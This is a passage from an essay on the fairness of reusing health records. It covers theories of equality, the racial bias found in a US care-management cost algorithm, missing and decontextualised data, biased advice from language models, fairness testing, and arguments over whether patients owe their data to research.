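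Most egalitarians would release both tools. They value equality, but they also value people's lives, so they can hold that levelling down is better in one respect and much worse overall. Parfit (2012) did not think this answered the objection, arguing that a moral theory can reach the right verdict overall and still be implausible about what makes an outcome better or worse. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin replied that the objection can be resisted because it assumes that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. People who think it is bad for the wicked to fare better than the good, even when this hurts no one, already reject that assumption.

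Other egalitarians, whom Parfit called deontic egalitarians, do not claim that inequality is bad in itself. He called those who do telic egalitarians. Deontic egalitarians object to unjust treatment, and can hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. The anti-inequity condition fits this view fairly well, since it restricts what data users may do and does not imply that every gap is wrong. A deontic egalitarian would allow both tools but might object to the developer's conduct, for example if the developer had tested the second tool only on better-off patients.

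Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. This depends on how badly off that person is in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who struggle to breathe but would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian would approve both tools, but the view makes more difference when choosing between designs. Suppose that another version of the first tool would leave 9 deaths in the better-off group and 13 in the worse-off group. It would save eight lives instead of nine, but seven of them would be in the worse-off group, so a prioritarian might prefer it. It is unclear how many lives one should give up for this, because, as Parfit conceded, the view leaves open how much priority the worse-off should get.

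Sufficientarians think what matters is whether everyone has enough. In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Roger Crisp (2003) rejects equality because of the levelling-down objection. He also rejects priority, because it can favour small benefits for people who are well off over much larger benefits for people who are even better off. If 12 deaths per 1,000 were an acceptable risk, the better-off group would have had enough before the tool arrived, and the worse-off group would still not have enough with it. A sufficientarian would approve the tool, ignore the ratio and focus next on the worse-off group. The threshold is hard to choose, though, because the figures give no reason to prefer 12 to 8. The four lives saved in the better-off group also seem to matter wherever the threshold is set.

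So none of these views supports withholding the first tool, except perhaps an extreme egalitarianism that cares only about the ratio. Public health writers agree, and Whitehead and Dahlgren rule out levelling down altogether. Under Norheim and Asada's definition, people should have equal health unless equality is possible only by making someone less healthy, or technology allows no further improvement. They add that even a fair reduction in inequality can lower average health too much. According to Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), machine learning researchers have been less careful, often making an algorithm perform equally well for different groups by making it perform worse for some of them, without justifying this.

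The anti-inequity condition is therefore too strict if it forbids every use that widens a gap. It is easier to defend if it forbids only those uses where the user could reasonably have avoided widening the gap. The access body could approve the second tool on condition that the developer finds out why it fails the worse-off group and tries to fix it. But if the developer does nothing, the access body must either withdraw a tool that saves lives or leave its condition unenforced.

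### The baseline

Whether a use worsens a gap depends on what the result is compared with. Today's gap can be a misleading baseline because death rates change for many reasons. Suppose deaths were already falling, and without the first tool the rates would have been 9 and 16 by the time hospitals had installed it. With the tool, they are 6 and 15. The resulting gap of 9 is narrower than today's gap of 10, but wider than the gap of 7 that would have existed without the tool.

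A gap can also widen after a tool is introduced even though the tool kept it from widening further. Suppose a hospital closure would have raised deaths in the worse-off group from 20 to 24, but the tool keeps them at 20 and cuts deaths in the better-off group from 10 to 8. The difference grows from 10 to 12, but without the tool it would have grown to 14, so it would be a mistake to blame the tool for the increase.

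The gap expected without the project is the right baseline in principle, because causing something means making a difference to it. Some health economists already work this way. The protocol *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations* sets out how to measure an intervention's effect on unfair inequality by comparing it with an alternative. This baseline also captures harms that are easy to miss, such as the deaths that follow if a hospital closes a clinic in a poor district to pay for the tool.

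Nobody can observe the expected gap, and applicants have a reason to make a pessimistic forecast because it makes their project look better. An access body could ask for both comparisons, require the applicant to justify the forecast, and later check it against similar hospitals that did not adopt the tool.

Judging a project against the expected gap also has a moral weakness, because a project passes the test if it leaves unchanged an unjust gap that would have persisted anyway. Anyone who thinks developers owe something to the patients whose records they use will want to compare the project with the best version the developer could reasonably have built. By that standard, a tool that leaves 15 deaths in the worse-off group is open to criticism if 12 was achievable, regardless of how the gap changed.

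### Responsibility for later decisions

*Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd et al., 2025) defines data equity as the fair and inclusive representation, collection and use of data, aimed at not introducing or worsening systemic biases. It concludes that data equity is an essential first step but does not guarantee equity in the decisions that follow.

Suppose the university team correctly finds that old people in the countryside fall more often when they take the new drug. An insurer reads the paper and raises premiums for rural pensioners, and some of them drop their insurance and go without treatment. This is an inequity, but the team's work was sound, and doctors needed to know about the risk.

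If the team could foresee the problem, the insurer is not solely to blame. On some deontic views, as Parfit noted, the team could still blame the insurer alone, because people need be concerned only with the inequalities they themselves produce. Whitehead and Dahlgren argue that good intentions are not enough and that policymakers must watch for harm. They cite health reforms that made sick people pay more for care and so pushed some of them into poverty.

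The insurer bears most of the responsibility, because it made the decision and could have made a different one. The team shares some of it if the misuse was foreseeable and the team could easily have prevented it, perhaps by leaving out figures for individual villages. But suppressing the finding altogether would leave rural patients taking a drug that makes them fall. A developer that licenses a model has more responsibility than a team that publishes a paper, because it can choose its customers and restrict what they do. An access body can write similar restrictions into a permit, but binding an insurer that has only read the results would require a law about insurance.

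### Stigma without a change in health

Suppose a study of reused records describes the people of a named town as reckless about their health. They are insulted, but none of them gets sicker. *Connecting the Dots* (Council of Canadian Academies, 2023) lists stigmatisation among the risks of sharing health data. It is less clear whether stigmatisation is also a health inequity.

Stigma alone is generally not an inequity under Braveman and Gruskin's definition, which covers disparities in health or its social determinants. They treat prestige as part of a group's social position, so an insult can make a group more disadvantaged without changing its health. In practice, stigma and health are hard to separate. Braveman and Gruskin point out that how much many conditions impair people depends on whether others stigmatise or accept them. Whitehead and Dahlgren warn that a programme for poor people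 can stigmatise them so much that they avoid the help on offer. An access body should therefore treat likely stigma as a risk to health, even before anyone has measured an effect.

If the access body could somehow be certain that nobody's health or care would suffer, the study of the town would not cause a health inequity. It could still be unjust, just as a slander wrongs its victim even if it has no further effect on him. But if "health inequity" covered every injustice to a group, an access body could no longer measure it. The Ontario working group's separate principle of protecting groups from harm covers the insult to the town more directly.

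## How reuse of health data produces inequities

Health records are a by-product of care, so they reflect who gets care as well as who is ill. A patient who regularly sees doctors tends to have a fuller record than an equally sick patient who cannot get an appointment. Researchers and developers who reuse the records can turn that difference into a new disadvantage, usually without meaning to. The best-documented case is an American algorithm that treated low health care spending as a sign of good health.

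### A misleading target

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and other help. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

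The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses and test results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients with the same score as white patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Yet the algorithm was good at predicting costs, its official purpose, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

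The fault lay in the model's target, the quantity it learned to predict, which was spending on care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that discrimination by doctors, mistrust, and problems with transport, work or childcare may have kept some Black patients from getting care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

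The study's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no real model could know in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that they trained on the hospital's own data, changing only the target:

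| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random from each band of risk scores.

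Black patients made up only 11.9% of the whole sample, so comparing enrolment with population share would have shown them to be over-represented. The unfairness appears only when one compares enrolment with illness. The study shows that the software gave Black patients less help than their illness warranted. It does not show that the software widened the gap beyond what doctors would have produced without it, because the study had no comparison hospital that used no algorithm.

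### After the 2019 study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include a better version in a later release.

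*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method for catching a bad target earlier. It compared possible targets using just 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and could identify the less biased one. A hospital could run such a check before paying for a full model. But somebody still has to propose the alternatives, which requires knowing what the model is for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

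Milliman, which sells risk models to the health industry, tested two of its Medicare products and reported no sign of racial bias. A vendor's finding like this is reassuring only if the test compared risk scores with how ill patients were, because the algorithm in the 2019 study would have passed a test that compared scores with cost.

Predicting illness may still be the wrong goal, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help. A patient in a coma, for example, gains nothing from a nurse's phone call about appointments. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders et al., 2026) followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics ranked patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while another switched to ranking by how much the programme would probably reduce those visits. The switch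 led to 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, and the effect was similar across racial groups and between men and women.

This is encouraging, but the clinics were not randomised. Researchers from Waymark, the company that ran the programme and is paid out of the savings, also took part in the study. Both groups of clinics drew their patients from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of hospital use, so people who stay away from hospitals despite being ill may have been left out of the comparison.

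A 2024 US rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids the healthcare providers it covers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through software that supports decisions about patients. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. The rule on decision tools is not among the cancelled provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), so it remains in force.

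According to a letter from HHS, the US health department, users must also make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination when a tool's inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. The cost algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to check for some kinds of discrimination but could plausibly have thought it need not check for racial bias. The general prohibition would still apply, but a hospital that never checked would be unlikely to discover that it was violating the rule.

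### People missing from the records

Even a well-chosen target will not help people who are missing from the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this happens. Some people never enter the records because they cannot reach a doctor or because their clinic cannot afford to compile data. A dataset drawn from large city hospitals leaves out people in remote places, such as Ali. Most health datasets come from a few countries.

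Other people have health records but are hidden or left out in the datasets built from them. A dataset's builders may merge small ethnic groups into "other", or delete patients who do not fit one of two gender categories. If they record ethnicity poorly or not at all, developers cannot tell which ethnic groups are missing. Alderman and colleagues cite a tool for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data included too few of them.

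Average accuracy hides this problem. If a group makes up 5% of patients, and a model is correct for 60% of them and 95% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 93%. Developers can give the group's records extra weight in training, but if the data include only ten such patients, the extra weight adds no information about others in the group.

Opt-outs can have the same effect, depending on who opts out. If 5% of patients object and they are a random sample, a study of falls is almost unaffected, but if most of them belong to one community that distrusts the health service, the study may have no data on that community. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, found several publications warning that low trust can reduce participation in AI research and make the data less representative.

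Opting out protects a person from misuse of their data, but it makes the records slightly less useful for everyone like them. It would be wrong to blame people for opting out, particularly where earlier researchers gave their community good reason for distrust. Removing the right to object would fill the gap in the research data, but it might also lead some people to tell their doctors less or avoid care, which would leave gaps in the records themselves. Making research more trustworthy would take longer, but it is probably the only remedy that does not make the distrust worse.

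### Lost context

People can also misread a record when they do not know how the hospital worked. Maris and colleagues studied this problem through a Dutch project that uses patient records to detect kidney injuries caused by drugs. They reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops, with 17 and 13 participants, including kidney patients, doctors, pharmacists and AI developers.

Participants gave the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may knowingly accept that risk to save the patient's life. The record shows a drug followed by a kidney injury, and a model could learn to treat a sound decision as a mistake. Doctors may also not record well-known side effects. One general practitioner said recording side effects could take up to 30 minutes, so the records of a busy practice will probably make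 its drugs look safer than they are.

Payment and equipment affect records too. Hospitals that earn more for certain diagnoses tend to record them more often. A missing test result may mean the doctor thought a disease unlikely, but in a poorer clinic it may mean there was no laboratory. A model trained on data from well-equipped hospitals could classify untested patients at poorer clinics as healthy. Losing this context can create inequity because well-equipped hospitals supply much of the data, and the errors affect patients elsewhere.

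Maris and colleagues use the term "clinical tropism" for the tendency of AI systems to reproduce the routines of the places that supplied their training data. A model trained on one hospital's prescriptions learns what that hospital's doctors usually prescribe, which is not always what works best. Doctors may then trust the model's advice because it sounds familiar.

A model's wrong predictions can appear correct when they affect treatment. Suppose a model is trained on records from a hospital that used to stop treatment early for patients with a certain disability. It predicts that such patients will die, so doctors withhold treatment and the patients die. The new records match the prediction, and developers use them to train the next version. Checking the model against outcomes would not reveal the error, because its predictions helped cause those outcomes.

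Most of the evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence about cost. Fourteen of the 25 publications were commentaries, and the workshops were small and covered one disease in one country. They make it plausible that lost context harms patients, but they don't measure how often.

A tool's poor performance can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone tested it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. A test covering 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. The test does not establish that lost context was the cause, or that some groups fared worse than others. But doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out the error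 rate, and a failure confined to a small group would have been even harder to notice.

### Unequal access to the product

A model can work equally well for everyone and still widen a gap if some people never receive what it recommends. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) makes this point about the care-management algorithm. Even if a hospital had offered places strictly according to illness, enrolment would have depended on whether staff could reach patients and shared a language with them, and whether patients trusted the staff and could navigate the system. These factors vary with social position, and nobody can observe their effect until the programme is running. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals regularly report how the patients who enrolled compare with those who are ill.

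In the Washington study, staff engaged 2,845 of the 9,266 patients (31%), although they worked from barber shops, food banks and homeless shelters as well as by phone. Engagement was similar under both ranking methods, so better software did not bring in more people. For a programme like this, hiring another outreach worker might improve equity more than making the model more accurate.

Some clinics cannot use the product at all. Maris and colleagues note that adapting an AI system to local conditions requires heavy investment in data integration, testing, infrastructure and clinical expertise, and that many health organisations lack the secure infrastructure to run one. One patient at their workshops had a general practitioner who still preferred pen and paper. That practice contributes little data and would also find it hard to use a model trained on other people's, so its patients are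 both underrepresented in the data and less likely to benefit from the model. Price is another barrier, and its size depends on the terms that companies negotiate.

### Advice from language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing, can change their medical advice when a prompt includes social or demographic details about the patient. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and varied these details while keeping the medical information the same.

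The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. Unequal advice can harm patients through too much care as well as too little, for example through a needless procedure or psychiatric assessment.

The study used written cases, so it measured advice rather than patient outcomes, and developers have since released newer models. Reused health records also play a smaller part here than in the cost algorithm, because language models learn mainly from general text. They play a larger part when a hospital trains a model on its doctors' notes, which contain judgements of patients as well as facts. Deleting the field for race would not remove a phrase such as "poorly compliant", which a doctor may have used more readily about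 some patients than others.

### Research that stigmatises a group

Some reuse harms a group through the conclusions people draw from it. In *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability* (2019), four researchers used genetic data on young people from the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort to argue that European ancestry predicted higher test scores. The cohort had recruited them through a children's hospital network where they had received care. Cleveland State University dismissed one of the four researchers in 2022, after the National Institutes of Health found that he had broken the terms of his access to genetic data.

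This kind of harm can occur without anyone breaking the terms. Anyone can use published results, including polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical associations between many genetic variants and a trait. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how advocates of race science now cite these scores together with ancient DNA. In April 2026, a Harvard team reported in *Nature* that combinations of variants that predict cognitive test performance in people today had become more common in West Eurasia over the past ten thousand years. This finding describes change over time within one region, so it does not rank races.

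The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) explains why such rankings are unsound. Racial categories do not map accurately onto genetic differences, and most genetic variation is shared across populations. Polygenic scores can differ between groups because of sample size, statistical artefacts or environment. The association condemned the misuse of behavioral genetics research and acknowledged that it continues.

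Researchers have little control over how others use a finding once it is public, even if they worded it carefully. In *Scarr-Rowe is Not About Race* (2026), for example, the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer accuses three defenders of race science of quoting half a sentence to suggest that he had urged a reanalysis of twin studies by race. He reproduces the longer passage, which he says expressed reservations about where such work might lead. This is one side's account of the dispute.

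An insult of this kind is not by itself a health inequity under the narrower definition, but it can lead to one. A community that finds hospital data about its children used in an argument about racial hierarchy has a good reason to refuse the next request. If it does, its members will be missing from research that might have helped them. An access body can refuse projects with a foreseeable risk of such an insult and penalise users who break the terms of access, but it cannot control what readers do with a published table.

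### Documentation and fairness testing

Alderman and colleagues developed the STANDING Together recommendations to make bias in health datasets visible before anyone builds on them. They began with a review of existing standards and a survey, then put draft recommendations to 194 participants from 25 countries. Participation fell to 106 in the second round of voting and 71 in the third, which covered a single late proposal. After a two-day meeting in Birmingham, 26 people agreed on 29 of the 32 candidate recommendations.

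Eighteen of these recommendations are for people who compile datasets, who should state where the data came from, which groups are present or missing, how they recorded each characteristic, and what patients were told about the use of their data. The other eleven are meant to help people who use datasets find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities. Anyone who cannot meet a recommendation should explain why and treat the gap as a possible source of harm.

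The agreement is real but somewhat less impressive than the number of people involved suggests. In the online rounds, a proposal was dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none were dropped. The recommendations are also voluntary, and a vote cannot show that following them makes models fairer. The recommendations most directly address lost context and people missing from the data. A dataset's documentation could include a warning that spending differs from need, but the developer would still have to choose another target for the model to predict.

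Research on testing and correcting models for bias also has gaps. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) analysed 467 studies. All of them used retrospective data, so none followed new patients to see whether a correction worked in practice. In 42.8% of the studies, researchers identified bias without offering a way to reduce it. Fields such as family medicine and oral health had fewer than five studies each.

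Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets. MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, was among the most popular. Public data make results easier to check, but researchers who rely on MIMIC may correct that hospital's biases while knowing little about the biases at other hospitals. The fairness literature could suffer from clinical tropism too.

The way researchers test for fairness is also a concern. In 93.1% of the studies, they measured fairness between groups, most often by checking whether a model performed equally well for each. The cost algorithm shows the weakness of this approach, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Equal performance is useful evidence only after someone has checked that the model predicts the right thing. Liu and colleagues also found that researchers looked mostly at race, sex and age.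 Far fewer considered language or education, either of which might matter more to whether patients understand the advice they are given.

### Helping and exposing the same people

Most of these remedies require more information about disadvantaged groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. In Ontario, data on hard-hit communities helped officials direct COVID-19 outreach.

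The same information can expose people. A record that gives a rare disability, a minority religion and a village may identify one person even without a name. Details that help a hospital find patients who need an interpreter could help others find immigrants, as the transfer of Medicaid records to immigration enforcement suggests. The danger tends to be greatest for small and unpopular groups, which models are also most likely to serve badly.

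STANDING Together recommends including relevant characteristics for each person, but giving only group totals where individual details could identify or endanger someone. This is sensible, but knowing that a dataset contains 40 patients from a minority is not enough to test whether a model works for them, because the tester has to know which predictions concern those patients.

An access body could reduce the conflict by keeping individuals' details in a secure environment, letting an independent auditor run the test there, and publishing only the error rates for groups large enough that their members cannot be identified. That would be enough to repeat the 2019 study. For very small groups, the auditor might have to combine several years of data or report the result privately to the developer.

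Secure storage does not protect patients from an authority with a legal right to demand the data. Where that risk is serious, a hospital may do better not to record a characteristic such as immigration status at all, even though nobody could then measure how well its models serve patients of each status. The patients at risk should have a large say in that decision, since they could be harmed by disclosure if the data is recorded and by undetected flaws in the models if it isn't.

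## Why fairness might require reuse to serve the public good

It is easier to see why a biased algorithm is unfair to the patients it harms than why a harmless use of health data should have to do any good. Suppose a hospital sells pseudonymised prescribing data to an investment fund that uses them to predict a drug company's sales. No patient suffers, the health gap between rich and poor stays the same, and the fund makes money. The sale meets the anti-inequity condition but fails the public-good condition, so anyone who calls it unfair needs an argument for the public-good condition.

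European data protection law requires the reuse of health data to be fair, but it is unclear what fairness means when the reuse is for research. *Conceptualizing fairness in the secondary use of health data for research* (2025), by Patricia Cervera de la Cruz and Mahsa Shabani, reviews 35 publications that argue about this question and identifies four themes: balancing individual and public interests, reducing imbalances of power, setting conditions for commercial involvement, and sharing benefits. Imbalances of power often lie behind health inequity, which the review does not treat as a separate theme. The review describes what writers care about without testing whether they are right, so their arguments still need to be examined individually.

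### A limit and a duty

The claim that health data should serve the public good can mean that people may use the data only for that purpose. This limit on use rules out the sale to the fund. The claim can also mean that people must use the data for the public good when they can, which is a duty to share. A hospital would breach this duty by turning away the university team that wants to study falls, and a patient who objected to the study might breach it too. Someone who cares mainly about privacy might accept the limit but reject the duty, while an enthusiast for open data might accept the duty and see nothing wrong with the sale.

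The public-good condition limits how health records may be reused. Most philosophers who write about health records have instead argued over whether patients have a duty to share them, because they wanted to know whether researchers may use records without consent. Showing that patients have this duty does not necessarily rule out a hospital selling their records to an investment fund.

### Reciprocity

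One argument starts from what patients have already received:

1. Patients get better care because researchers learned from earlier patients' data.
2. People who benefit from a shared practice owe it a fair contribution, if contributing is not too burdensome.
3. Letting researchers use one's records is a fair contribution and not too burdensome.
4. So patients ought to let researchers use their records for the benefit of later patients.

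The benefit from other people's data is clearest in genetics. In *Rethinking the ethical principles of genomic medicine services*, Johnson, Slade and colleagues (2019) point out that a laboratory can interpret a rare change in someone's DNA only by comparing it with results from many thousands of other people. They discuss Britain's National Health Service, which had introduced whole-genome sequencing into routine care the year before. Under what they call direct reciprocity, a patient who benefits from a database of these results should add their own data in return. Indirect reciprocity extends the obligation to everyone who might one day need the database, much as people pay for a fire brigade without expecting a fire. Johnson and colleagues also think it unfair to benefit from a collective effort without taking on any of the burden.

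The claim that patients owe data in particular is more doubtful. In *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, Chan and Harris defend the free-rider argument against Brassington, who objected that patients already pay for medical research through taxes or insurance. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, reply that money is no substitute, because research needs data as well as funds. Although researchers need somebody's data, a taxpayer who withholds hers may still have done her share, since people often contribute to a common project in different ways. The free-rider complaint is fairer against a genetics patient who withholds her data, because her own test would mean little without the same kind of data from others.

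The argument also assumes that patients have benefited from research, but some have benefited very little. Ballantyne and Schaefer quote a critic, de Melo-Martin, who observed that millions of Americans have little or no access to the benefits of biomedical research. They answer that nearly everyone gains from clean water, vaccination and other measures that research helped to establish. They add that patients who receive more care generate more data, so contributions roughly match benefits. Also, if disadvantaged groups withheld their data, health policy would fit their needs even less well.

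These replies help only a little. People owe a debt for clean water to engineers and taxpayers at least as much as to earlier patients. More care does not always mean more benefit, as Ballantyne and Schaefer concede. Black patients scored by the American cost algorithm had supplied claims data like everyone else, but the software offered them less help than their illness warranted. The danger of missing data gives disadvantaged patients a reason to contribute for the sake of people like themselves, but it does not mean they owe their data.

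The duty therefore weakens where a health system withholds the benefits. Johnson and colleagues make their scheme conditional on somebody addressing unequal access. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, goes further and considers it unfair to hold all citizens equally to the duty if they do not have equal access to the medical AI their records help to build.

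Many patients do feel moved to reciprocate. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study, people from patient organisations described sharing data as "giving something back", and one with a little-understood illness saw it as the only way to do so. Such interviews are good evidence of what motivates people, but they cannot show that those who feel no gratitude owe anything in return.

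Even if the argument from reciprocity succeeds, it gives little support for limiting reuse to the public good. Patients owe the fund nothing, because its profits do not pass on what earlier patients gave. But this means only that they may refuse to share their data with the fund. They may also agree to, just as a man may sell his car to a stranger he owes nothing.

### Easy rescue

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, although it will muddy his clothes. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply the same thought to health records, in a collective form:

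1. If an action costs each member of a group little, and together their actions benefit others greatly, each of them ought to do it.
2. Letting researchers use health records costs each patient little.
3. Research on health records benefits others greatly.
4. So each patient ought to let researchers use their records.

They imagine a country that could end its blood shortage if everyone posted a few millilitres in a special vial. No single vial would make much difference, but each person ought to send one.

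Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, objects that this is not a duty of rescue. If he sees a child bathing in a pond, he has no duty to buy the child an inflatable unicorn, however cheap it is and however much the child would enjoy it. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the principle survives if "benefit" is replaced with "prevent serious harm", which the study of falls might do. Müller objects that nobody is in danger when a patient shares a record, and that if an AI model later helps to save a life, the rescuer is the doctor who uses it. This seems less important, because someone who puts a lifebelt beside the pond, though not rescuing anyone, has much the same reason to act as the person who later throws it.

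Ploug's more serious objection is that patients can fulfil a duty to help others without sharing their data. Following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, he distinguishes a perfect duty, which specifies what one owes and to whom, from an imperfect duty, which leaves some freedom. The passer-by has a perfect duty to save that child now. Everyone has an imperfect duty to help people in need, but they may choose whom to help and how. A patient could give blood or support famine relief instead.

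This freedom makes most sense when helping in one way leaves less for another, as with donations to charity. Sharing a health record doesn't stop a patient from helping in other ways, such as giving blood. A better reason to leave the choice with patients is that, as Ploug argues, a health record is about somebody and contributes directly to a particular purpose, whereas a tax payment is impersonal and could go towards almost anything. A woman who thinks abortion is wrong may reasonably mind if her record helps to improve it, even though some of her taxes already do.

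To gauge how small the privacy risk of sharing health data is, Porsdam Mann and colleagues used the American government's list of privacy breaches affecting at least 500 people. Between the end of 2009 and April 2016, healthcare providers accounted for 68,735 breached records a year, or about 0.02% of the population. By comparison, about 0.7% of Americans were injured on the roads in 2009. The calculation leaves out much larger breaches at data management companies, because these companies do not carry out health research and would have lost the records anyway. Including them raises the yearly figure to about 0.33%. Neither figure measures the risk that research adds, which is unknown, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call their estimate a very rough approximation. They also point out that refusing consent does not make a record safe, since the hospital keeps it either way.

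Average risk figures don't show that some patients have more to lose from a leak than others. A leaked psychiatric diagnosis may lead to someone losing their job, while a leaked record of a broken wrist is a nuisance. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this, and would let research go ahead without consent where the risk is minimal. For riskier work, such as research on rare diseases or sensitive topics, researchers would have to ask for consent unless doing so was impracticable, in which case the benefits would have to outweigh the likely harm very significantly. Research with a significant chance of causing grievous harm could proceed only in an overriding emergency. The state would compensate people harmed by a breach without making them prove fault, because otherwise a few unlucky patients would bear the burden of something that benefits everyone.

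Ploug lists more harms, several of which don't involve leaks. He cites a study which found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 more a year than the average person. Such a figure could feed resentment of fat people, or demands that they pay for their own treatment, even if no one's record leaks. He also mentions that only ten of the 1,556 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2004 were for the most neglected tropical diseases, so health research may entrench inequality between countries.

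Some of this is unconvincing. The neglect of tropical diseases is a reason to fund different research, and it would continue if a patient in Copenhagen withheld her records. Stigma is harder to dismiss because it affects people whether or not their own records were in the study. A study may place a large burden on a stigmatised group even though contributing each record is a small one, and then the argument from easy rescue fails because it requires the burden to be small. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree that further marginalising a vulnerable group would count against a project, but they would weigh that injustice against the benefits. The anti-inequity condition is stricter because under it a large benefit cannot make up for an inequity that the user could have avoided.

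Like reciprocity, easy rescue supports a duty to share and leaves the fund alone. No child drowns because a hospital sells its prescribing data.

### Doing without consent

Even if patients ought to share their records, that duty alone would not entitle researchers to use them without asking. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would allow such use mainly because requiring consent can cause selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people in a study differ from the population it is about. A review of 17 studies of medical records found that patients who consented differed from those who did not in age, sex, race, education, income and health, but in no predictable direction. A later review found that only about half of patients consented. Registrations at the Hamburg Cancer Registry fell by 70% after a consent requirement came in.

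Ploug replies that a difference between patients who take part and those who refuse does not always distort the findings, that statisticians can sometimes correct for it, and that a distorted finding may never affect clinical care. He also argues that bias cannot create a duty to take part and is at most a reason to enforce a duty patients already have. His logic is right, but it remains hard to tell how much bias there is, because the evidence is in the records of the people who refused.

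Many ethics committees can waive consent only if asking patients is impractical. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that test for records from public health systems and rely on a stronger test of the public good. They think the loss of autonomy is fairly small, because a patient whose record is read keeps control over her body and the course of her life. In exchange, they want tight security, penalties for researchers who breach privacy, and a public database of approved studies. Sponsors would also have to let researchers publish freely, and nobody could patent the results.

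This proposal shows how an argument for a duty can also limit reuse. Ballantyne and Schaefer can excuse researchers from asking patients for consent only because the research will benefit the public. If it will not, the fund would have to ask each patient.

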